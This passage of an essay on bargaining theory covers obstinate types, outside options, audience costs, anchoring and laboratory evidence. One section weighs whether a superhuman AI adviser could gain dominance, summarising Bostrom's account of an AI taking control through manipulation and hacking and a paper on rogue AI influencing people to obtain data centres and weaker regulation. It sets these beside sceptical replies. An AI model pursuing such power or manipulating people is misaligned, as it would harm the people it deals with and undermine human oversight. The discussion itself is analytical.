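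A rational bargainer then has good reason to imitate an obstinate one. When offers follow each other quickly, if one side reveals that it is rational while the other might still be obstinate, it concedes to the other's demand almost at once. So each rational side repeats its demand, and its only decision is when to give up. The talks become a *war of attrition*, which the side willing to wait longer wins.

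This approach is appealing partly because it depends less on details of procedure. Abreu and Gul point out that in Rubinstein's model with quick offers, the split depends on how long each side takes to make a counteroffer. If the owner and buyer are equally patient, but she needs one day after a refusal and he needs two, she gets two thirds of the surplus and the price is 86.7 instead of 80. The price would still be 86.7 if the delays were one minute and two minutes. With obstinate types, these delays stop mattering once the sides have chosen their demands, as long as both can make offers often.

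The two sides, i and j, demand shares a_i and a_j of the surplus, which add up to more than 1. As before, r_i is the rate at which side i's gains lose value. *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes by Levin (2006), briefly derives how fast each side concedes.

Suppose side j is thinking of waiting a moment longer. By conceding now it would get 1 − a_i, so the delay costs it r_j × (1 − a_i) per unit of time. In return it has a chance that side i gives in first, which would bring it a_j instead of 1 − a_i, an improvement of a_i + a_j − 1. If side i gives in at the rate λ_i, side j is equally willing to wait or concede when

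r_j × (1 − a_i) = λ_i × (a_i + a_j − 1).

Side i therefore concedes at the rate

λ_i = r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

Both sides have to be indifferent in this way. If side j strictly preferred to wait, side i would gain nothing by holding out, and if side j strictly preferred to concede, it would already have done so. Oddly, the rate at which i concedes depends on j's impatience, because an impatient j will keep waiting only if i is likely to concede soon.

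Suppose the owner and the buyer each demand 60% of the surplus, so she insists on 84 million and he insists on 76 million. Both discount future gains at 10% a month. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 20% a month.

Obstinate types never concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be one. If the buyer starts with a 2% suspicion that the owner is obstinate, his suspicion grows to about 22% after a year and reaches certainty after 19.6 months. If the owner starts with a 1% suspicion about the buyer, hers would take 23 months to reach certainty. But both suspicions have to reach certainty at the same time. If the buyer became certain first, he would give in at that moment if he were rational. The owner would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, which would leave him no reason to keep waiting.

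The buyer's reputation has to catch up at the start, which can happen only if he sometimes yields immediately. Suppose one in a hundred such buyers is obstinate. If fifty of the hundred yield at once, the obstinate one is among the fifty who remain, so the suspicion about each of those doubles from 1% to 2%. The buyer, as the weaker side, therefore yields at once half the time. The owner gets 60% in those cases and expects the equivalent of 40% in the rest, an average of 50%. If the suspicions had been equal, neither side would have yielded at the start, and she would have expected only 40%.

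| Suspicion about the stronger side | Suspicion about the weaker side | Chance that the weaker side yields at once | Stronger side's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 1% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4% | 1% | 75% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 0.58 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.50 |

(Both sides demand 60% and are equally patient. In the first row neither side is stronger.)

A difference of one percentage point in how likely the owner seems to be stubborn is worth 4 million to her. But she can only end up with her own demand or the buyer's offer, so her share can't rise above 0.6 however stubborn she seems. It can't fall below 0.4 either, because she can accept the buyer's offer at any time.

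Larger demands widen these bounds and waste more of the surplus. If suspicions are equal and both sides demand 60%, each expects 16 million, so delay wastes at least 8 million of the 40 million. If both demand 90%, each expects 4 million and delay wastes at least 32 million. A side that raises only its own demand also weakens its own position. If both suspicions are 1% and the owner asks for 70% against the buyer's 60%, she yields at once about 68% of the time. Her expected gain stays at 16 million, while the buyer's rises from 16 million to about 20 million.

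### Where patience comes back in

Patience still matters in this model, and it matters more as obstinacy becomes rarer. Suppose both sides demand 60% and both suspicions are 1%, but the buyer loses value twice as fast as the owner. He yields at once 90% of the time. If both suspicions are 0.01%, that rises to 99%. Even if he has twice her reputation for obstinacy, 2% against 1%, he yields at once 80% of the time.

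Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as the chance that either side is obstinate shrinks towards zero. If the obstinate types make a wide enough variety of demands, each side's share is then inversely proportional to its rate of impatience, as in Rubinstein's model with quick offers. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, finds a similar result when commitments may fail to hold. As both sides' power to commit fades, the outcome approaches the weighted version of Nash's solution.

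So when few bargainers are stubborn, the two views can agree on the price, but they need not. In *Optimally stubborn*, Sanktjohanser studies a related game in which any feasible payoff can arise in equilibrium when the chance of a stubborn opponent is small. Whether a small chance of stubbornness determines the split depends on how the theorist models stubborn people, and nobody knows which model fits a particular buyer.

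### A rival bid against feigned obstinacy

Pretending to be obstinate works badly against someone with an outside option. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, add outside options to this kind of bargaining. If leaving is better than accepting the other side's inflexible demand, only one equilibrium remains, and in it each rational side reveals that it is rational as soon as it can. They report a similar result when only one side has an outside option, or when the option arrives later.

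Suppose the owner has a firm rival bid of 78 million and the buyer insists on 76 million. She would never accept his offer, because she could sell to the rival for 78 million. A rational buyer who kept pretending he would pay no more than 76 million would lose the company, so he drops the pretence and bargains in the ordinary way. If the two are equally patient, the price is then about 80 million.

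This changes the value of a second bidder. Under the outside option principle, a bid of 78 adds nothing for an owner who would get 80 anyway. If she might face a war of attrition, the same bid can raise her expected gain from 16 million to about 20 million, even though she never takes it. The bid protects her only against offers below 78. A buyer who stubbornly offers 79 can still wait for her to give in, because 79 is better for her than leaving to take the other bid.

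### How people behave in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested this theory in *Bargaining and reputation* (2015) by planting obstinate players in a bargaining experiment. Subjects named their demands and, if these clashed, chose repeatedly between insisting and giving in. Subjects imitated the planted players, and the broad pattern matched Abreu and Gul's theory, but they made aggressive demands more often and held out for longer than the theory predicts.

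*The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports an experiment in which students in Norway and Denmark exchanged offers over a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some sessions a quarter of a subject's opponents, on average, were computer players that never took less than 70%, and the subjects knew this. If everyone were rational and knew it, the opening demand would be about 53%, but 45% of the subjects' opening demands were for exactly 70%. That share fell to 13% when either side could leave and each would then receive a third of the sum. This is a large effect, and it is the one Compte and Jehiel predict.

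In sessions without computer players, the option to leave made almost no difference. About one opening demand in ten was for more than two thirds of the sum, whether or not players could leave. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people imitate obstinacy when they share a belief about what an obstinate person would demand, and that the computer players had supplied that belief. In a real negotiation nobody announces that a quarter of buyers insist on 70%, so the calculation with suspicions of 2% and 1% is more useful for explaining how reputation works than for predicting any particular price.

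The outside option also failed to save money overall. It reduced delay, but in 16 to 18% of human pairs the second player left at once. Each player then received only a third of the sum, and the remaining third was lost. Most of these departures followed greedy demands, but some subjects left when accepting would have paid them more, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute to a dislike of unequal offers. They also estimate that 10 to 13% of their subjects were themselves obstinate, because they made demands that the other side nearly always refused. An adviser who assumes that every stubborn opponent is pretending will therefore sometimes be wrong.

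### Threats between states

Misjudging resolve is more dangerous in disputes between states, because it can lead to war. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) began *Rationalist Explanations for War* with the puzzle of why states fight at all. War is costly, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. State A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, so any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both.

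One of Fearon's explanations for why they might fight anyway is that each state knows its own resolve better than its rival does and has a reason to exaggerate it. In his argument, resolve partly means how much cost a state will bear over the issue, so it helps set the state's reservation price. Suppose B can't tell whether war would cost A 10 or 30. A refuses anything under 50 if it is resolute, but would accept 30 if it is irresolute. It would claim to be resolute in either case, so B learns nothing from the claim. If B offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 30, it keeps 70 when A is irresolute and gets a war worth 30 to it when A is resolute. B therefore does better on average by offering 30 whenever it thinks A is more likely to be irresolute, and this will sometimes lead to war even though a settlement could have left both sides better off.

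Diplomats can't solve this problem by talking, because an irresolute state can use the same words as a resolute one. Fearon had proposed a way out in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who threatens in public and then backs down may face a penalty at home, which political scientists call an *audience cost*. If that penalty is equivalent to 25 for the irresolute leader of A, accepting 30 leaves him with 5, so he would rather fight, which is worth 30 to him. An irresolute leader has reason to avoid a public threat that could trap him like this, so making one is some evidence of resolve. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders can send such signals more easily, because voters can remove them from office.

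Historians and political scientists have found only weak evidence for this. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined international crises and found that audience costs seldom worked as the theory requires. Leaders preferred ambiguous threats that left them a way out, and the public cared more about the policy itself than about whether the leader had kept his word. Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, studied a dozen crises between great powers and found none in which audience costs were crucial. The preference for ambiguous threats is a serious problem for the theory, which requires leaders to give up their way out. The rarity of punished leaders is weaker evidence against it, because leaders who fear punishment will avoid empty threats. Even a very public stand can fail to bind a government, as when the Greek government won a referendum against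 its creditors' terms in 2015 and then conceded.

This suggests that reliable commitments are harder to find in politics than in examples about houses and bets. That is consistent with Schelling, who wrote that whether someone can find an effective commitment depends on who and where they are.

### What an adviser can supply

An adviser could do much of the work of designing a commitment for the owner of the company. It could work out how large a forfeit has to be, choose a third party whom the buyer can't easily approach, and draft a public statement that she couldn't quietly abandon. It could also look for signs that the buyer has already bound himself. A superhuman system might do all this far better than a lawyer.

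The owner would still bear the risk. If she binds herself to refuse everything under 95 million and the buyer leaves, she loses the 20 million she would have gained by selling at 80 million. A better adviser can estimate the chance of that more accurately and tell her to drop a bad plan, but it can't take the loss for her. The buyer believes her commitment because she would bear that loss herself.

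Wording is a poor substitute for that exposure. A system could write a superb letter saying that she will never go below 95, but an owner who is ready to accept 80 could send the same letter. If every seller has access to such letters, buyers will learn to ignore them. In Abreu and Gul's model, she benefits from the buyer's suspicion, before the contest begins, that she is obstinate, and a rational owner can't strengthen that suspicion through behaviour that every rational owner would copy.

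Being known to take good advice could even lower the owner's share. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 2% chance that the owner is obstinate, and the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that he is. He then learns that she follows a system famous for its good judgement, and his estimate falls to 0.5%, which makes her the weaker side. With both demanding 60%, her expected share drops from 0.5 to 0.4, a loss of 4 million, before the system has given any advice about the price. This is Schelling's point about the sophisticated negotiator, and it gives her a reason to keep the adviser secret.

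### Agents that can show each other their policies

AI systems that bargain for themselves might escape some of these limits. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI agents that may be able to make commitments that humans can't. Each agent eventually settles on a *program*, a procedure that determines what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. This program can depend on the other agent's program.

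This makes conditional commitments possible. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, an agent, Alice, demands everything if she can prove Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. If Bob's program gives in to any firm demand, he gets nothing. If it is a copy of hers, neither can prove the other would give in, and they can settle on half each. If he has bound himself unconditionally to 70%, they fight. So an agent doesn't have to choose between making a rigid demand and giving way to whoever commits first, but a fight is still possible.

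Before they settle on programs, the agents can also open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. Alice might close hers so that Bob gains nothing by committing early, since she won't find out. Schelling noticed that a negotiator whom messages can't reach has the same advantage. The danger is also the same in both cases, because the other side may be using the same tactic.

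DiGiovanni offers this as a starting point for research. The model covers only two agents at a time, all commitments are fully credible, and neither agent has private information. He doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium, so the model doesn't give a particular split to compare with Nash's or Rubinstein's.

Alice's promise is credible because Bob can check the procedure that will make her decision. The buyer of the company can't check how an owner who only takes advice will decide. Even if she proved to him that the system would always recommend refusing offers under 95, she could still ignore it and sell at 80. To make the system's policy binding, she would have to let it decide, and it would then no longer be only an adviser.

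## The view that skill decides much, and superhuman skill more

In most of the models so far, the owner and the buyer know that they have 40 million to divide. But people who teach negotiation think that real negotiators seldom know how wide the zone is, and that they overlook terms both sides would prefer and make mistakes a better negotiator could avoid or exploit. If they are right, a more skilled negotiator could gain a lot.

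Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had co-written a standard text on game theory, developed this approach in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). He wanted to advise one side on how to act against people as they actually behave, mistakes included. A seller facing Rubinstein's perfect reasoner only has to calculate the best opening price, but with a real buyer the best price depends on what the buyer knows, fears and is likely to get wrong. A seller who judges these things better will choose a better opening price.

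In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), David Lax and James Sebenius built on Raiffa's work and divided the negotiator's job into *creating value*, which means finding terms that enlarge the surplus, and *claiming value*, which means getting a larger share of it. Schelling had made nearly the same distinction thirty years earlier, but he then wrote almost entirely about claiming.

### A trade worth 30 points to each side

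In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher and Ury advised negotiators to find out why people want what they demand. One of their examples is the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967. Egypt insisted on getting all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping some, so any line on the map would have left one of them dissatisfied. But Egypt cared most about sovereignty, while Israel cared most about keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. They agreed that Egypt would get the whole peninsula back and that large parts of it would be demilitarised.

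The same thing can happen in the sale of the company. Suppose the two sides have agreed on a price of 80 million, but not on when the buyer pays or how long the owner stays. The owner wants all the money at signing and would rather leave at once. The buyer would rather pay over four years and wants her to run the company for that time. Each side divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much they matter to it. The owner has debts to repay, so she puts 80 points on payment and 20 on leaving. The buyer has plenty of cash but no manager, so he puts 20 on payment and 80 on keeping her.

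| Payment | Owner's stay | Owner's points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at signing | None | 100 | 0 |
| All at signing | Four years | 80 | 80 |
| Half at signing | Two years | 50 | 50 |
| All over four years | None | 20 | 20 |
| All over four years | Four years | 0 | 100 |

Splitting each issue down the middle looks fair and gives each side 50. If the owner gets her way on payment and the buyer gets his on her stay, each side has 80. If they trade the other way, with the buyer deciding payment and the owner deciding her stay, each has 20.

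Nash's rule also leads to the deal that gives each side 80. If both sides would have 0 without an agreement, the product of their points is 6,400, the largest any terms give. The owner could still gain 10 points by leaving after two years instead of four, but the buyer would lose 40. Two perfectly rational people who knew each other's priorities would therefore make the trade at once. The negotiation teachers and the theorists disagree about whether real people do.

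*Lose-Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) combines the results of 32 experiments that included issues on which both sides wanted the same thing. People failed to notice this about half the time, and about a fifth of the time they settled on something that both liked less. These failures are striking because the two sides didn't need to trade anything, only to discover that they agreed. But most of the subjects were students bargaining over invented cases, and companies with lawyers on both sides would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

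If a point is worth 200,000 to each side, moving from 50 points each to 80 adds 6 million to each side's gain, or 12 million in total to a surplus of 40 million. The owner doesn't have to outwit the buyer to share in this gain. She may not keep exactly half of it, because the buyer can agree to the trade and ask for a lower price in return. The two sides then have to divide the extra 12 million as well, and alternatives, patience and resolve matter again.

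### Why openness is risky

Some people miss such trades because they assume that whatever is good for the other side must be bad for them. Others see that a trade may exist but don't want to reveal their priorities.

Suppose the two sides settle on the best terms they can find that give them equal points. If both are honest about their priorities, each gets 80. Now suppose the buyer falsely claims to care equally about both issues. On his stated priorities, the trade seems to give her 80 and him only 50, so he asks to pay some of the money later to make the points equal. They settle on a four-year stay with about 77% of the money at signing, which is really worth about 62 points to her and 85 to him. If she also makes the same false claim, no trade seems to help either of them, and they might as well split each issue evenly, which gives each of them 50.

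Lax and Sebenius called this tension the *negotiator's dilemma*. The information that helps two people create value also helps one of them claim it. In their version, being open with a secretive opponent leads to the worst result, so both sides are tempted to be secretive. The open side does better here, since an honest owner facing a dishonest buyer still gets 62 points instead of 50.

A skilled negotiator can sometimes learn the other side's priorities without asking. The owner could let the buyer choose between two packages. In the first, she stays for four years and gets three quarters of the money at signing. In the second, she doesn't stay and gets half the money at signing. Both are worth 60 points to her, but the first is worth 85 to the buyer and the second only 10, so his choice shows her what he cares about. To hide it, he would have to ask for the package worth 10 to him and risk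 getting it.

Raiffa suggested another way round the problem in *Post-Settlement Settlements* (1985). After two sides have signed a deal, they can tell a third party their priorities in confidence and ask for something better. If either side rejects the proposal, the original deal stands. If the owner and the buyer had signed for 50 points each, the third party could propose the terms worth 80 each, and neither would have a reason to refuse. An AI system could do this job well, since the job requires calculation and discretion but no authority. But both sides would have to trust the system enough to answer honestly, and the buyer is unlikely to trust one that works for the owner.

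Even an adviser that works for one side can often help create value. The buyer can see that the new package is better for him just by reading it, without having to believe a threat or a promise. Advice alone can therefore deliver better trades more easily than it can deliver the commitments that Schelling described.

### First offers as anchors

Much of the research on claiming is about the opening offer. An *anchor* is a number that pulls people's later estimates towards it, even when they have good reason to ignore it. In a demonstration from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked the people watching what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

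An opening offer is a more persuasive anchor than a number from a wheel, because it might contain information. A buyer who hears an asking price of 110 million may start looking for reasons why the company could be worth that much. Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie combined the experiments on this in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006) and found a correlation of about 0.50 between the opening figure and the final price, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Opening figures therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in prices, a large effect for research on human behaviour.

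Raiffa had noticed something similar in his classes. Once both sides had made an opening offer, the midpoint was a good forecast of the final price, as long as it fell inside the zone. If the buyer opens at 60 million, an owner who opens at 110 million instead of 100 million moves the midpoint from 80 million to 85 million, though in Rubinstein's model she would gain nothing by opening higher.

The correlation overstates the effect of a bold opening whenever negotiators choose their own openings. A seller with a good rival bid is likely to open high and also to sell for more, and the higher price may be due to the rival bid. Analyses of completed sales alone also omit the negotiations in which the opening was so high that the other side left.

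Orr and Guthrie found that anchors had less effect when negotiators were experienced and when they had plenty of information about what was at stake. But anchors still influence experts. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale showed estate agents a real house with different asking prices. By Kahneman's later calculation, the agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for business students. The agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

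Making the first offer is simple and seems to help more. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found that whoever made the first offer usually got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its own target or on its opponent's alternatives to a deal.

An AI adviser could easily prompt a buyer to do this, and could give him an independent valuation before he hears the asking price. An owner with a brilliant adviser might therefore gain a lot from her opening offer against a buyer with no adviser, but much less against a buyer with a merely competent one. Skill at creating value remains useful when both sides have good advisers, because they should find more of the trades that benefit both.

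### Bostrom's argument from skill to power

If a better negotiator gets better terms, an AI that negotiates far better than any human might get far better ones, and might use them to gain advantages unrelated to the original sale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general argument of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was writing about an AI that tries to take control of the world, and bargaining was only one of the things it might do.

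Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to such a system. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives them as improving its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The system wouldn't need all six at the start, because it could use a few strong skills to acquire others. For example, a system that is good at AI research could build itself better social skills.

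Strategising and social manipulation could play the same part. A system that can plan well enough to reach distant goals can work out what money, machines and allies it still needs. If it can also win people's support, it can get them to supply these, and so gain economic or military capacities through conversation.

The conclusion is less sweeping than it looks, because Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that could out-negotiate any living person one-on-one would still fall well short if people could pool what they know, warn each other and use their own AI systems. The argument shows how far a system could get with such a skill, but not that a very good negotiator would have it.

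The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned an earlier step. Bostrom began the chapter by observing that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. As *Superintelligence 8* quotes him, Davis replied that a much larger increase had come before humans appeared and had given nobody such power. He suggested that a superintelligent computer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. The objection is fair, but it shows only that more intelligence need not bring more power, not that it won't.

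An objection in the discussion beneath the summary applies more directly to bargaining. One reader imagined an AI that only traded shares and gathered trillions of dollars. Another answered that the world would close its stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. People can likewise stop negotiating with someone who always wins. The owner's buyer can walk away, and future buyers may insist on sealed bids or fixed prices if they hear that her adviser can talk anybody into anything.

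### Could advice alone be enough?

A more extreme claim is that a system could become dominant with only the power to advise and persuade. The argument is that a sufficiently persuasive system can get people to do anything they are able to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supports part of this. It compares superhuman persuasion with an adult's ability to talk a child into something bad for the child, and adds that AI systems found Go strategies that the best human players had not foreseen. Until capable robots are common, a rogue AI would depend on people to act in the physical world. By influencing them, it could obtain more data centres, weaker regulation and more advanced robots, which would increase its power further.

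But that paper describes an agent that has its own goals and might also use money or blackmail. A purely advisory system can act only through its client. Faithful advice can make that client dominant only if the client follows it, the people on the other side keep giving way, and the gains build on each other.

Suppose a firm gets half the surplus in its deals, and its capital grows by 5% a year as a result. An adviser that won it 60% of the surplus would raise the growth rate to 6%, and after fifty years the firm would be about 1.6 times as large as without the adviser. If the adviser won the entire surplus, the growth rate would be 10%, and the firm would be about ten times as large as without the adviser. But the firm's partners would have to keep making deals for fifty years while gaining nothing from them, and never find an equally good adviser.

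The arithmetic assumes that the firm's opportunities stay the same. An adviser that found new products, allies or investments could raise growth by much more, but that gain would come from outside the negotiation. Those who think advice could bring dominance must rest their case mostly on such gains, or on persuasion so strong that people accept deals that leave them worse off than no deal.

### Doubts about persuasion

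Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that persuasion will become so strong. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They argued that many areas are unpredictable enough that trained people already do almost as well as is possible.

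Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is only about persuading people to act against their own interest. If an adviser talked the buyer up from 80 million to 95 million, he would still gain from the deal. He would act against his interest only if he paid more than the deal was worth to him, as he would at 105 million. A superhuman adviser could therefore win nearly the whole surplus even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right. If they are wrong, even the buyer's reservation price is no longer a reliable limit.

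*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, calls both predictions baseless and argues that events are already refuting them. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which reported that language models had passed the median member of the public and projected that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That is strong evidence of rapid progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about beating trained people, and the institute projects only that AI will match them.

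The evidence on persuasion is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that people in the usual tests have little or nothing to lose. They might be persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, for example, which people often do willingly. More recent results are impressive, but the complaint still partly applies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions and professional fundraisers at raising donations. But the donations came out of a £1 bonus, and they note that experienced negotiators might do better. The critical reply also points to suicides, and to an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II, that followed long conversations with chatbots. These cases show that the stakes can be high, but not that AI is better than a trained human at persuading people to harm themselves,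 because nobody measured what a human would have achieved with the same people.

The reply's most telling argument is about teams of people and AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. For years, the chess champion Garry Kasparov held that a human working with a computer would beat the strongest computer alone. According to the reply, the human stopped adding anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess but think speed was the reason. Whether bargaining is similar depends partly on how quickly the client has to respond. An owner who can take a day to answer each email can use all of her adviser's analysis, but she can't do so in the middle of a meeting.

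### Doubts about long-range strategy

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept in their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, that AI may far surpass people at many tasks, but they have doubts about planning. They expect AI's advantage to be greatest in work that people can evaluate quickly. A bridge design can be tested before anyone builds it, while a company's ten-year strategy can't be judged with confidence until the company has tried it.

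In their view, the real contest would therefore be between AI systems with long-term plans and people who use AI for short-term tasks. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They conclude that a long-term AI system "will likely not have a significant advantage over humans assisted with short-term AIs". They say at the start that they phrase their claims more confidently than they can prove.

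Their main reason is that the future becomes unpredictable however clever the forecaster is. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan succeeds only if the planner predicts every step correctly, and that an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 80%. On a one-step plan, the AI's advantage is 10 percentage points. The advantage is largest at six steps, where the AI succeeds 53% of the time and the person 26%. At thirty steps, the AI succeeds about 4% of the time and the person almost never, so an elaborate plan is a poor bet for either. Barak and Edelman similarly expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at horizons that aren't too long.

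The weakness of this reasoning is that good strategists revise their plans. A negotiator who can reconsider after each move doesn't have to predict thirty moves at the outset, and a small advantage at each step might add up. A reader of the essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that people can't match, so showing that most such plans fail isn't enough.

Barak and Edelman also point to Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information well were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range. This is suggestive but weak evidence about superhuman systems, because it compares people who are all fairly close together in ability. It also shows who gets the job, which may depend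 on connections and ambition as well as on who would do it best.

They compare social manipulation to trying to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child, where being much more intelligent doesn't help very much. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses an adult and a child to make the opposite point, and both comparisons are partly right. Adults fool children about things that children don't understand, but they have less success when the child knows exactly what it wants and is holding it. A buyer who is unsure what the company is worth is like the child who doesn't understand, while a buyer whose board has told him not to go above 85 million is closer to the child holding the toy.

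Neither pair of sceptics denies that AI could help in a single sale. By Barak and Edelman's test, a sale is fairly short-term work, because it ends within months and produces a price. They describe an "AI advisor" that suggests decisions and explains how each would improve something measurable, but leaves the choice to people. They are sceptical of strategies that nobody can explain and that a client would have to follow blindly for years.

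### Where the predictions differ

The three views of bargaining predict different results, which researchers can measure. The table shows what each view predicts if one feature of the company's sale changes and everything else stays the same.

| Change | Alternatives and patience decide | Credible resolve decides | Skill decides much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people negotiate with the same facts | Prices hardly differ | Prices end up near one side's demand, and some talks stall | Prices differ widely, and the same people keep doing well |
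| The owner gets a rival bid of 75 when she would have sold at 80 | No change | She stops giving in to stubborn offers below 75 | The price rises if she uses the bid well |
| The owner gets a better adviser | She gains until she makes no more mistakes | She gains little unless she can make her refusals believable | She keeps gaining as the adviser improves |
| Both sides get excellent advisers | The price moves to the one the theory predicts | Deadlock becomes more common if both sides commit themselves | They find more trades, and their claiming skills partly cancel out |

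The case for a superhuman adviser depends on how its owner's gains change as advice improves beyond the best human level. Differences between human negotiators can show that skill matters, but not how much room there is above the best of them. Chess turned out to have a great deal of room above the best humans, while noughts and crosses has none because an attentive child can already play it perfectly. A sale with one price and well-known limits may be closer to noughts and crosses, while a merger with fifty open issues leaves a better negotiator far more room to improve the result.

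## Whether outcomes follow alternatives and patience as the theory says

Negotiating skill can affect the price less if alternatives and patience already determine it. The outside option principle is easy to test because its predictions differ from those of splitting the difference. Under the principle, a rival bid matters only if it beats the price the owner would get anyway, while under splitting the difference, weaker bids matter too. Economists have looked for these patterns in experiments where students divide small sums and in workers' pay.

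### A £7 cake that shrinks

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared the two rules directly. Pairs of subjects took turns proposing how to divide £7, and the sum shrank by 10% after every refusal. When the second player received an offer, he could accept it, refuse it, or leave and take an outside option worth nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the game.

| Second player's option | Prediction if the option is only a floor | Prediction if the two split the rest | Where agreements gathered |
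|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £3.32 | £3.50 | Near half |
| £2 | £3.32 | £4.50 | Near half |
| £4 | £4.00 | £5.50 | Near £4 |

The £2 option is the most informative case, because the outside option principle and splitting the difference give predictions more than a pound apart. That option made little difference to what players agreed. With the £4 option, second players settled for about what they could have had by leaving. The outside option principle clearly predicted the results better than splitting the difference.

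This is weaker evidence that people reason like Rubinstein's bargainers. His formula gives the second player 47% of the cake when there is no outside option, which is hard to tell apart from an equal split chosen because it seems fair. A rule that economists call *deal-me-out* predicts almost the same agreements without any calculation about delay. Under this rule, two people divide everything equally unless one of them could do better by leaving, in which case that person gets as much as they would by leaving. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, found that a version of this rule also did best in an experiment on informal deals that people might be tempted to break.

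### The same test with better options

Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues, in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, repeated the test in Oslo between 2021 and 2022. The cake was worth 80 units, and each player had an outside option of either 20 or 60. As in the original experiment, only the player responding to an offer could leave, and if they did, the other got nothing. The cake and the options shrank by 10% each round. In some sessions the experimenters assigned the options at random, and in others players earned them in a ten-minute decoding task, with the half who did better getting 60.

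The table shows the responder's share of the cake. In cells with two figures, the first is for random options and the second for earned ones.

| Responder's and proposer's options | Predicted share | Average share, all games | Average share, agreements only | Games in which the responder left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 47% | 48%, 47% | 52%, 50% | 11%, 13% |
| 20 and 60 | 25% | 52%, 42% | 53%, 49% | 7%, 30% |
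| 60 and 20 | 75% | 70%, 70% | 66%, 63% | 47%, 58% |
| 60 and 60 | 75% | 75%, 71% | 74%, 69% | 33%, 40% |

Responders with the better option got much more, and whether they had earned that option made no significant difference. Brekke and colleagues conclude that the outside option principle is strongly present in the data. The averages for all games support this, but they include responders who left with 60, which is exactly the predicted 75% of the cake, so departures move the averages towards the prediction. When only the responder had the better option, responders who reached an agreement took about 65% of the cake on average, although they could have had 75% by leaving.

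The theory's predictions were least accurate when the proposer had the better option. Suppose he could leave with 60 and the responder with only 20. If she refuses his first offer, the cake shrinks to 72 and his option to 54. She would then have to offer him at least 54, leaving her at most 18, so she should accept 20 at once. But responders who reached an agreement in this position got about half the cake. An option seems to have had the predicted effect when its owner could take it immediately, but not when its effect depended on thinking one round ahead. Proposers may also have understood their advantage but thought it unfair to use it.

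Both sides lost money when responders left, which shouldn't happen if all players are rational and know that the others are too. Responders left in 26% of games with random outside options and 41% with earned ones. Many of those who left had received a first offer below their outside option. Responders who received such an offer eventually left in 80% of games when options were random and 65% when they were earned.

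Good advice could have prevented some of this. Suppose a proposer offers an even split, 40 units each, to someone who can leave with 60. If she leaves as often as responders did after low offers, he averages at most 8 units with random options and 14 with earned ones, even if he gets 40 whenever she stays. Offering her 60 would leave him 20 if she accepted. He only needs to see that the split he considers fair gives her less than leaving would.

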